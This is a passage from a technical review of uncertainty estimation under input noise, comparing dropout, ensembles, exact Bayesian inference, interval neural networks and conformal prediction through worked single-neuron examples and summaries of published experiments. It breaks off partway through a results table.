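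Stronger noise can make a score fall. Suppose the neuron is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and dropout is applied to the result. On the clean input, the output is 1 and the dropout variance at p = 0.1 is 0.111. Noise of (−1, 0.5) changes the weighted sum to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the output is 0. Every dropout pass also gives 0, as do both ensemble members, whose sums are −0.25 and −0.75, so both scores are zero even though the error is 1.

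Converting outputs to probabilities can also hide disagreement. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability q with respect to the raw output is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but 0.0099 at q = 0.99. If noise pushes a prediction to a wrong answer with q = 0.99, the same spread in the raw outputs looks about 25 times smaller in the probabilities than it would at q = 0.5. The factor also appears in Wager and colleagues' formula for logistic regression, where it makes dropout training favour confident predictions.

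A predicted variance has a different weakness. Its loss function compares the variance with the squared error only on training inputs. If those inputs are clean and the target values contain random errors with a variance of 0.01, the variance output settles at 0.01. On inputs with σ = 0.5, the neuron's mean squared error is 0.51, but the variance output may well stay at 0.01. Another network with the same training loss could output 10 instead, because the loss doesn't constrain the output on noisy inputs.

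Training on noisy inputs would change the weights as well as the predicted variance. For linear regression, Wager and colleagues recover the known result that training with additive noise is equivalent to penalizing σ² Σ wⱼ², which is the same as the error term. The network therefore becomes less sensitive to noise, and its variance output fits the error that remains.

Giving the network the noise level as a second input doesn't always help. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich found that only some approximate Bayesian methods could use it, in particular ensembles and Flipout, which learns a distribution over the weights.

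### Why exact Bayesian inference can do worse

Dropout and ensembles are often described as approximations to Bayesian inference that take less computation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that more exact Bayesian inference is less accurate than ordinary training on many corrupted images. This suggests that the weaknesses of dropout and ensembles under noise don't come only from the approximation.

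A Bayesian network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before training, and combines it with the data to get a posterior:

p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) · p(W)

Here W is the set of all weights and D the training data. The prediction is the average of the network's outputs over many weight settings drawn from the posterior, called a Bayesian model average. Izmailov and colleagues drew the settings with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that would reproduce the posterior exactly if it could run forever. Even for small networks, one run took one and a half to three hours on eight processors. They compared the HMC average with the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which ordinary training with weight decay approximates.

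Their explanation starts with the dead pixels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. Let v be a first-layer weight attached to such a pixel and V all the other weights. On every training image v is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on any output, and p(D | W) depends only on V. If the prior treats v as independent of the rest, then

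p(v, V | D) ∝ [p(D | V) · p(V)] · p(v)

The lemma is that the posterior splits into two factors, and the factor for v is its prior. Training therefore leaves v as random as before, however many digits the network is trained on. The MAP solution instead sets v to the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual bell curve.

The random weights make no difference until a corrupted image has a corner pixel that isn't black. Suppose the example neuron has a third input, always zero in training, with a weight that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If noise sets this input to 3, the output is 4 for one weight and −2 for the other. The average is still 1, but the variance has risen from 0 to 9. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally for Bayesian linear regression with a zero-centred prior. Noise in directions that the training data never covered raises the uncertainty but does not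 change the prediction. This makes the uncertainty a cautious proxy for error. If the corner pixel has nothing to do with the digit, the increase is a false alarm, but the model could not have learned that from the training images.

With a ReLU, the random contributions no longer cancel. The two outputs become 4 and 0, so their average is 2 instead of 1. A MAP solution with a weight of zero would still output 1. A stronger formal result applies to networks with ReLU-type units and bounded weights. If a dead pixel is bright enough and the top class is clearly separated from the others, the random weights determine which class a sampled network predicts, regardless of the rest of the image.

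Real datasets have few pixels that are always zero, but the argument applies to any linear dependence in the inputs. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but leave the difference between them at the prior. Noise that makes the pixels unequal lets that random difference affect the output. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights all over an image, so an always-black corner is less of a problem for them. The relevant dependences in these networks are within the small patches that the first layer processes.

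Izmailov and colleagues checked the mechanism on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly the prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variance damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP solution, while the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variance. The mechanism also predicts that Gaussian noise should do more harm than shifting a digit sideways, because Gaussian noise adds variance in every direction, including the unused ones, whereas a shift leaves the small patches much as they were.

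### Accuracy and calibration on corrupted images

The accuracies of a fully connected network on noisy MNIST images follow this pattern. The middle row of the table shows mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that needs less computation because it gives each weight its own normal distribution and treats the weights as independent.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
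|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

On clean digits the three are nearly equal in accuracy, but with Gaussian noise HMC is 27 points below MAP. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy under the brightness corruption only from 22.3 to 23.4 percent, so too few samples can't be the reason. The convolutional network also did poorly under brightness and fog. With one of the priors, its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 percent.

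CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results. A small convolutional network with HMC was more accurate than a deep ensemble on clean images but less accurate than a single MAP solution on most corruptions, including all four kinds of noise. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found the largest gap, using a bigger network, a ResNet-20. Under the strongest pixelation, its Bayesian average was right 44 percent of the time, against 69 percent for MAP, although it was 5 points better than MAP on clean images. It is less certain that unused directions explain the pixelation result, because the direct evidence for that mechanism comes from MNIST.

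Training on fewer images leaves more directions unused, so reducing the training set is another way to test the idea. With 50 MNIST training digits, HMC classified 53.4 percent of clean test digits correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for MAP. With 1,000 training digits, both classified about 90 percent correctly.

A model that is often wrong can still have a good uncertainty score if it is suitably unsure. Izmailov and colleagues also measured calibration, using the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On average, the Bayesian network had a better ECE and log-likelihood than MAP, so its confidence seems to have fallen along with its accuracy on many corruptions. But it was worse than MAP on both measures for impulse noise and pixelation at the highest severity, and much worse than deep ensembles under heavy corruption. The Bayesian average's uncertainty is therefore a better proxy for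 error than its accuracy suggests, but it is still not dependable.

### Priors that suppress unused directions

Izmailov and colleagues tried several standard priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and all of them still did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog, although changing the prior should help if the trouble comes from weights that keep their prior distribution. Sharpening the posterior to concentrate on the most probable weights helped with noise but not much with other corruptions.

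They then designed a prior for the purpose, called EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights the covariance

aΣ + εI

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a is a scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is just ε, so the weights stay close to zero, much as they do in a MAP solution. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of image patches instead of whole images. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

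EmpCov raised the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7 to 58.3 percent under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7 to 96.5 percent under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant whose log-likelihood and ECE consistently matched those of deep ensembles, which matters more than accuracy for its use as an uncertainty score. But the Bayesian average was still less accurate than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, and EmpCov made little difference on MNIST images with altered brightness or added fog.

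Brightness and fog need a different remedy because they change the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to each of the filter's outputs. If the result is negative enough, the next ReLU sets the whole output to zero. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero. With it, the Bayesian network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and one that reduces digits to their edges. Unlike EmpCov, it did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise.

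Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, correct the data instead of the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms a batch of corrupted inputs, and the values in later layers, so that their means and spatial correlations match those of the training set. It reuses existing HMC samples, which avoids repeating the compute-intensive sampling. On CIFAR-10 at the highest corruption level, it improved accuracy by 24.6 percent for HMC and 12.4 percent for ensembles, and the two then performed very similarly. However, it needs a batch of inputs with the same corruption, which a doctor looking at a single scan doesn't have.

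EmpCov assumes that anything constant in the training data is irrelevant. That is sensible for noise in the corner of a digit, but dangerous for a feature that matters and happened not to vary. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) address such features in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*. They note that in a standard Bayesian network the posterior over the weights does not depend on the new input, and they let the prior depend on that input as well as on the training inputs. When a previously constant feature takes a new value, the prior spreads out and the prediction becomes less certain. EmpCov keeps the prediction stable in the same situation. The right choice depends on whether the new variation is noise or information, which is impossible to tell from the training data alone.

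### Why cruder approximations escape

Deep ensembles do better under corruption than HMC because their members are approximate MAP solutions. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero unless the training data counteract it, and averaging ten networks trained this way leaves the unused weights near zero. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from a network close to the MAP solution. Izmailov and colleagues argue that if a broken dependence does not affect the full network's predictions, it should not affect those of the partial networks that dropout creates. The same argument applies to SWAG, which builds its distribution over weights from the last steps of ordinary training.

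Mean-field inference avoids this problem for a different reason. A linear dependence usually involves a combination of several weights, and because mean-field inference treats every weight separately, it can't keep that combination at its prior while the data determine other combinations. It has no such protection against a true dead pixel, which involves one weight at a time. A more flexible approximation that allowed any correlation between weights would have the same problem as HMC.

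Dropout and ensembles protect accuracy by leaving out possibilities that the data can't exclude, but this doesn't make them better at estimating uncertainty. It also keeps their uncertainty scores from changing with noise in the corresponding input directions. An unchanged score is correct if that noise is harmless. Noise in directions that the network does use still produces the same errors as in the linear neuron, and dropout and ensembles mostly miss them.

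### What ensemble spread estimates

Weight decay is only part of the explanation, because without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues without weight decay, networks that started with smaller weights were more robust to most corruptions. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives what this does to an ensemble's score. The setting is a linear model with more inputs, d, than training examples, n, noise-free training data and no weight decay. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. If the starting weights have standard deviation s, the ensemble's variance at an input x is

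s² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x in the directions that training never covered. Exact Bayesian inference with a prior of standard deviation α gives α² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's score is therefore wrong by a factor of (s/α)², which can be any size and depends on a setting that people choose to make training run well. In simulations with 60 inputs, 20 examples and 256 members, the ensemble's variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 percent.

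Young's formula can be combined with the one for the linear neuron. In those simulations, 40 directions have no training data, and the weights in each direction have variance s² across the members. Additive noise therefore raises the disagreement by 40s²σ² on average. At σ = 0.5, the increase is 0.1 if s is 0.1, and 10 if s is 1. The same noise can therefore raise one ensemble's score 100 times as much as another's, even if both fit the training data equally well.

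Disagreement between networks can also vanish while the uncertainty remains. Young gives the example of a coin that lands heads either 10 or 90 percent of the time, when the data don't show which. Networks trained on many such problems all learn to answer 50 percent, so they agree. With eight small networks, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. However, this result applies to networks that learn from many small datasets, and Young considers the formula with the starting weights closer to ordinary deep ensembles.

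*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. It studies models with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer, large enough to fit all the training data. The variance across such models equals the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model. It therefore estimates how much a larger network would change the prediction, not how wrong the prediction is. Earlier analyses reached more favorable conclusions about ensembles because they assumed that the random features follow a Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard reference for uncertainty. Dern and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't hold for realistic features.

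*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It splits epistemic uncertainty into a part due to random choices in training and a part due to which examples are in the training set. To measure both, Jain and Bates repeatedly gave the training examples random weights and trained an ensemble on each weighted version. The part due to the training set was only 11 percent as large as the other on CIFAR-10, 30 percent on ImageNet and 37 percent on a set of news articles, but 66 percent on a collection of 900 skin images. An ordinary ensemble captures only the part due to random choices in training. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with that part, so Jain and Bates conclude that it covers most of the epistemic uncertainty.

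Young and Dern and colleagues would agree that the spread reflects the randomness of training, but they disagree with Jain and Bates about whether that randomness is a good estimate of what the model doesn't know. Jain and Bates's theory assumes plenty of data, a model that can represent the truth and a single best setting of the weights, and they concede that the last two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Young's linear model has no single best setting because it has more weights than examples. Jain and Bates also didn't corrupt the inputs in any of their four tasks, so their results don't show whether the training randomness that ensembles capture grows with the errors that noise causes.

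## What the mathematics says about interval scores

An interval neural network gets its score from a single calculation instead of several predictions, so fairly simple arithmetic is enough to work out how noise affects the score. Its training loss also leads to a guarantee about how many correct values the intervals contain, which neither dropout nor ensembles offer.

Networks with interval weights date back to at least 1993, according to *CreINNs* (2024). Oala and colleagues adapted them to add intervals to an existing network without retraining it.

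### How the network computes an interval

Every trained weight W gets a range from W_lo to W_hi, and every bias b gets a range from b_lo to b_hi. Both ends start at the trained value. Further training moves the ends apart but always keeps the original value between them.

The input passes through the layers by interval arithmetic, which finds the smallest and largest value each operation can produce. Multiplying the range [0.9, 1.1] by 2 gives [1.8, 2.2], while multiplying it by −2 gives [−2.2, −1.8], because a negative number turns the largest weight into the smallest product. The formulas for the first layer therefore treat positive and negative inputs separately:

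a_hi = ρ(W_hi · max(z, 0) + W_lo · min(z, 0) + b_hi)

a_lo = ρ(W_lo · max(z, 0) + W_hi · min(z, 0) + b_lo)

Here z is the input and ρ the activation function, usually a ReLU. The next layer receives ranges instead of numbers, but after a ReLU none of them is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter:

a′_hi = ρ(max(W_hi, 0) · a_hi + min(W_hi, 0) · a_lo + b_hi)

a′_lo = ρ(max(W_lo, 0) · a_lo + min(W_lo, 0) · a_hi + b_lo)

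This step repeats up to the output, whose ends are Φ_lo(z) and Φ_hi(z). The score is the distance between them. One calculation per end makes about two forward passes in total. (Code that uses ordinary matrix products needs four per layer, though half the entries are zeros.)

In a network with several layers, the two ends of the interval are safe bounds on what the network could predict if its weights varied within their ranges, but they are not always exact, as Oala and colleagues describe them. Suppose a hidden unit has the range [0.9, 1.1], two units in the next layer both copy it, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. This excess width can build up from layer to layer. In their 2020 preprint, Oala and colleagues warn that intervals can grow exponentially in very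 deep networks, and they suggest using a small learning rate or training only the ranges in the last several layers.

### What the loss rewards

For a target x, the loss is

max(x − Φ_hi(z), 0)² + max(Φ_lo(z) − x, 0)² + β · (Φ_hi(z) − Φ_lo(z))

summed over all pixels and training images. A target outside the interval adds its squared distance to the nearest end, and β sets the price of width.

For the interval [0.7, 1.3], a target of 1.5 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.10. Raising the upper end to 1.45 lowers the loss to 0.0775, but raising it to 1.5 gives a loss of 0.08. The loss is lowest when the target lies slightly outside the interval, β/2 above the upper end.

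Oala and colleagues recommend a β similar to the network's mean absolute error, which seems too high. If the errors on an input are symmetric, targets exceed the prediction by half the mean absolute error on average, counting targets below it as zero. When β equals the mean absolute error, that average is already β/2, so the best interval has zero width. Only inputs with larger errors than average get a wider interval. In their CT experiment, β was 0.0001, although the root mean squared error was about 0.027. Unless a few pixels caused nearly all of that error, β was much smaller than they recommend.

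### One neuron with noisy inputs

The neuron from the previous section has weights (1, −1) and gives the correct output of 1 for the input (2, 1). Let each weight have a range of width 0.2, so that the weights run over [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9]. The output then runs from 0.9 × 2 − 1.1 × 1 = 0.7 to 1.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the score is 0.60. For any input, the width is

0.2 · (|x₁| + |x₂|)

The interval's width depends only on the size of the input. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 makes the inputs smaller almost as often as it makes them larger, so the mean width rises only from 0.600 to 0.602, while the mean absolute error rises from 0 to 0.56. The interval contains the correct output for every clean input but for only about 33 percent of the noisy ones.

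For example, noise of (−0.5, 0.5) turns both inputs into 1.5. The interval becomes [−0.3, 0.3], which is as wide as before, and the correct output of 1 is far outside it. As with the two-member ensemble, the width depends on the sum of the noise values, while the error depends on their difference, so at a fixed noise level the width is almost no help in identifying wrong outputs. With a ReLU after the neuron, noise of (−1, 0.5) reduces the width to zero, as it did with the dropout and ensemble scores.

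Inputs near zero behave differently, because noise can hardly make them smaller. An input of exactly 0 adds nothing to the clean width, but at σ = 0.5 it adds 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 on average. A picture with a large black background could therefore get noticeably wider intervals when it is noisy, but the increase still doesn't match the error. Four times as many such inputs add four times the extra width but only double the typical error, because independent errors partly cancel.

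Noise in an input widens the interval only if that input varied in training. If the input was always zero, like a corner pixel in images of digits, the upper and lower bounds on its weight never affected the loss, so they stay where they started, at the trained weight. Noise in that input then adds no width, even though it causes an error if the weight isn't zero. Under exact Bayesian inference, such a weight keeps all of its prior uncertainty, so the noise does add width.

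The output bias can also widen the interval, by the same amount for every input. Oala and colleagues say their network captures noise in the data this way, but it works only if the training data contain the noise. If the neuron's training inputs have noise of σ = 0.5 and β is 0.1, the best interval is about 1.53 wide and contains 72 percent of the targets. The weight ranges supply 0.60 of that width at the input (2, 1), and a bias range can supply the other 0.93. On clean training data the neuron makes no errors, so widening the bias range would not reduce the loss. If the bias range has widened during training on noisy data, the extra 0.93 applies to clean inputs too, and it does not grow if σ later doubles.

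Interval arithmetic also works with fixed weights and a range for each input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use this form in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, a layer's outputs before activation have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r. A range of ±0.5 around each of the neuron's two inputs gives a radius of 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 and a width of 2, over three times the width from the weight ranges.

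This interval is certain to contain the correct output if neither input has moved by more than 0.5. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, it contains the correct output 84 percent of the time. But choosing the ±0.5 requires knowing roughly how strong the noise is. For a linear neuron, the interval's width is also the same for every input, so it can't be used to rank errors. In ordinary deep networks the bounds are often loose, though Gowal and colleagues found that including them in the training loss makes them much tighter.

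The two kinds of range can be combined. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) feeds interval inputs to networks with interval weights in models of physical systems. For the example neuron, the combined width is 2.6, of which 0.6 comes from the weights and 2 from the assumed noise.

### The coverage bound

The guarantee for interval networks starts from the β/2 in the example above. Suppose training has reached a minimum. Raising every upper end by a tiny amount δ reduces the squared terms by 2δ times the average distance of targets above the interval, and it adds βδ for the extra width. At the minimum these two effects cancel, so

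E[max(x − Φ_hi(z), 0)] = β/2

where E is the average over the training distribution. The same holds for targets below the interval, so the average distance outside it is β.

Markov's inequality does the rest. If a quantity is never negative and averages β, it can reach λβ in at most a fraction 1/λ of cases, because more cases would push the average above β. Therefore

P(Φ_lo(z) − λβ < x < Φ_hi(z) + λβ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

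With λ = 10, at least 90 percent of targets lie within the interval widened by 10β on each side. For the synthetic signals in the original experiments, β was 0.002, so the margin was only 0.02. The bound does not apply to the unwidened interval, which in practice contained 89 percent of the targets on those signals and 76 percent on CT scans.

The 90 percent is an average over the training distribution. If one training image in ten is noisy, the bound would still hold if every target in the clean images lay inside its interval and every target in the noisy images lay 10β outside its interval. In the main text of the 2020 preprint, the guarantee is stated for each input separately, but the derivation in the appendix establishes it only on average. The appendix also contains a weaker result for individual inputs: coverage is at least 1 − α for a share of at least 1 − 1/(λα) of them. For λ =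 10 and α = 0.1, this minimum share is zero. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage for 90 percent of inputs requires λ = 100, and therefore a margin of 100β.

The 2021 paper correctly states the bound as an average over pairs of inputs and targets. It then concludes that a pixel with a small score is very likely to have a small error, which doesn't follow. If 5 percent of pixels have small scores, all of them could be among the 10 percent that the bound allows to fall outside their intervals. A network could even satisfy the bound with intervals of one fixed width, since the argument only requires that the output bias can shift all the ends together.

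None of this protects against noise that first appears after deployment. For the example neuron at σ = 0.5, adding a margin of 0.02 to each side of the interval raises coverage from 33 to 35 percent.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction also guarantees coverage, and it works with any network, however badly trained. The 2020 preprint sets it aside because its main assumption, exchangeability, rarely holds in practice. But the bound for interval networks assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution, and noise violates that assumption too.

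Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the common split version. A trained model μ makes predictions for n labelled examples that were not part of its training, and the absolute errors |Yᵢ − μ(Xᵢ)| are put in order. The interval for a new input X is

μ(X) ± the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. Examples are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when they are independent draws from one source. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old ones, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th. No margin is necessary.

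If only the new input is noisy, its error tends to rank among the largest. Calibrating the example neuron on inputs with noise of σ = 0.1 gives an interval of ±0.233, which covers 90 percent of correct outputs at that noise level but only 26 percent at σ = 0.5. The width is 0.47 in both cases because this basic version of the method uses the same width for every input.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a bound on how much coverage such a change can remove. The loss is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the neuron's errors at the two noise levels, the distance is 0.647, so the coverage is at least 25 percent. The true coverage is 26 percent.

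Computing this distance requires knowing how large the errors are on noisy inputs, which users can't measure without labels. The same paper calls estimating the distance impractical when the distributions are unknown. Barber and colleagues point out that comparing whole inputs instead of errors can make the distance extremely large when the inputs have many dimensions, which makes the bound uninformative. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces this distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. For the neuron, the two distances are equal.

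Calibrating on clean data can reduce coverage on noisy data. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction*, Scemama and Kapusta (2023) compared conformal sets of labels with simple sets, which include the most probable labels until their probabilities add up to 95 percent. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the simple sets from an ordinary network contained the correct label for only 88 percent of images, so the conformal step enlarged them from 1.38 to 2.12 labels on average. Sets from a mean-field Bayesian network contained it for 99 percent, more than required, so the conformal step reduced them from 2.97 to 1.85 labels. These smaller sets are more likely to miss the correct label when images are corrupted.

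### What noise-robust versions guarantee

The simplest fix is to calibrate on data with the same noise as the new inputs, which makes the calibration and new examples exchangeable again. For the neuron at σ = 0.5, this gives an interval 2.33 wide with 90 percent coverage. This method needs labelled examples and a good estimate of the noise.

Other methods require only a limit on what the noise can do. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, assume that the noise raises most errors by at most ε, while a share ρ of cases can change in any way. If F(q) is the share of calibration errors no larger than q, the coverage of an interval ±q can fall to

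F(q − ε) − ρ

but no lower. To compensate, they use the calibration error at level 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α and add ε to it. In their tests they added uniform random noise to the pixels of handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs and changed up to 5 percent of the labels. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage the stronger the changes were, while the robust version kept at least 90 percent.

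That result is a weaker guarantee than it appears. The theory derives ε from the largest possible slope of the error score, but Aolaritei and colleagues found that this gives a very loose bound, so they used a slope of 2, which was sufficient in their experiments.

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, combine conformal prediction with bounds on the network's output over a range of inputs, like those of Gowal and colleagues. The resulting intervals contain the correct answer with the chosen probability for every perturbation within the range. They tested the method on networks that predict the total reward of agents in a small simulated world. As the attack on the inputs grew from 0.01 to 0.04, the coverage of standard intervals fell from 87.1 to 74.5 percent, while their average length grew only from 0.480 to 0.490. At 0.04, the robust intervals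 covered 97 to 98 percent and were 0.81 to 0.86 long. Jeary and colleagues note that for large networks the bounds become either too slow to compute or too loose to be useful.

The table below compares the methods on the example neuron. The second row uses the correct ε and ρ for this noise, but a user would have to guess these values.

| Interval for the neuron | Width | Coverage at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
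| Calibrated at σ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 26% |
| The same, with ε = 1.11 and ρ = 0.05 | 2.77 | 95% |
| The same, with an input range of ±0.5 | 2.47 | 92% |
| Calibrated at σ = 0.5 | 2.33 | 90% |

None of the interval widths change with the noise. The robust intervals keep their coverage because they are already wide enough, but a user can't tell from them whether a particular input is noisier than usual.

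Randomized smoothing is another approach, in which the user deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the inputs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add it once to each calibration example and each new input, which keeps them exchangeable. If the added noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker then changes the new input by a total length of r, the coverage is still at least

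N(N⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.1 and r = σ/2 this is 78 percent, and calibrating for 96 percent brings it back to 90. The guarantee is an average over the added noise, and an attacker who knew the exact noise values could break it.

The length r is the square root of the summed squares over all pixels, so this kind of guarantee is a poor fit for ordinary random noise. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each has a length of about 2.8. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, the guaranteed coverage is about one in 100,000. The actual coverage is probably far higher, since random noise rarely points in the worst direction, but the theorem doesn't show this. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) aims for coverage only for most perturbations from a given distribution.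 This avoids having to allow for the worst direction, but it requires knowing the distribution.

Missing measurements cause a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), a search program chose which entries to delete from medical data to do the most damage. With fewer than 30 percent of the values missing from a single column, coverage fell more than 8 percentage points below its 80 percent target. This happened with both standard conformal prediction and a variant designed for missing values, whose guarantee assumes that values don't go missing systematically. Errors in the calibration targets are less dangerous. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports that if the errors only spread the targets out, the intervals keep their coverage but become much wider than necessary.

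## Experiments on small problems where the noise is known

For a single neuron, researchers can calculate by hand how noise affects an uncertainty score. The closest equivalent for trained networks is an artificial problem where researchers add the noise themselves, so they know roughly how large the errors and scores should become.

### A blurred signal

Before their CT experiments, Oala and colleagues tested dropout, predicted variance and interval networks on artificial signals of 512 numbers. Each signal is flat except for jumps at random positions. To blur a signal, they split it into 512 frequencies and multiplied the j-th by

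s_j = ((512 − j) / 511)⁸

The blur leaves the lowest frequency at full strength but reduces one halfway up the scale to about 1/256 of its strength. The network must restore the sharp signal from the blurred one, a task known as deconvolution. Of the 2,000 pairs of blurred and sharp signals, 1,600 were for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

In one version of the experiment, Gaussian noise affects only the measurements. In the other, it affects the sharp signal as well:

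y = A(x + η₁) + η₂

Both noises have standard deviation σ, and the target now includes η₁. The blur removes about 94 percent of the variance of η₁, so even the best possible network can recover little of it and will have a typical error of nearly σ or more. A score that estimates the standard deviation of the error should therefore also be nearly σ or more.

The dropout score failed to capture the noise. The predicted standard deviation rose with σ, and the interval width rose more, which Oala and colleagues took as a weaker reaction from the predicted variance. But the two scores are on different scales. With Gaussian errors and this experiment's β of 0.002, the training losses give these correct scores:

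| Standard deviation of the error | Best predicted standard deviation | Best interval width | Coverage of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.388 | 95% |

When the error doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the best standard deviation rises by 0.05 and the best interval width by 0.22. The interval curve would be more than four times as steep even if both scores were perfect, so its steepness is not evidence that intervals are the better score.

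The table also makes the 89 percent coverage in the 2020 version harder to interpret, because it is a single figure for the whole task. That figure is about right for Gaussian errors of 0.05 but too low for errors of 0.1. The same version reports that the interval can indicate which side of the prediction the target is more likely to be on, which a standard deviation can't do. The prediction is often closer to one end of the interval than to the other, and the target was on the longer side 62 to 75 percent of the time.

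### Did the networks train on the noise?

The explanations Oala and colleagues give strongly suggest that they retrained the networks at each noise level, though neither version of the study says so explicitly. They attribute the wider intervals to the last layer's bias ranges, which can widen only during training. A frozen network also does not receive the test targets as input, so noise in them could change its score only through the small part of η₁ that remains after the blur. The 2020 version explains the dropout result by saying that the network "is trained to steadily predict the mean", which makes sense only if the training data were noisy.

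The experiment therefore tests noise that the network saw in training, so it doesn't contradict the calculation that unseen noise barely widens an interval. This inference is less certain for the version with noise only on the measurements, because that noise does reach a frozen network, but nothing in the study suggests that this version used a different procedure.

Retraining also makes the comparison unfair to dropout. Oala and colleagues' dropout score leaves out the constant for output noise in Gal and Ghahramani's formula. They could have refitted that constant each time they retrained at a new noise level, and it would have captured noise of constant strength much as the bias ranges did.

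A later experiment found that dropout does react to noise in the targets, but not usefully. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a wavy curve with one input, using 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the middle. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled using a variant of HMC. With 50 points, raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 clearly increased the dropout spread. But the spread was about equally large everywhere, including in the gap, where both reference methods became less certain. Using the true noise level in the training loss didn't make the spread resemble the noise.

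The Bayesian network's score hardly changed near the training points when the noise quadrupled. This is probably because Djupskås and colleagues usually left the observation noise out of its predictions to focus on model uncertainty, and omitting that noise can make even a reference method appear insensitive to it.

### Telling the network how noisy its input is

A network might do better if it were given the noise level. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich built networks with two inputs, one for the data and one for the standard deviation of the noise. They tested dropout, Flipout, ensembles of five networks, DropConnect and DUQ. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of random units. DUQ measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the typical representation for each class.

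The experiments used three problems. In Two Moons, the network decides which of two interlocking half circles a point belongs to. In Fashion-MNIST, it sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. The third problem is regression on a wavy curve. The networks were trained at one noise level and tested at others. On Two Moons, for example, the training level was 0.2 and the test levels went up to 2.

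| Method | Two Moons | Fashion-MNIST | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
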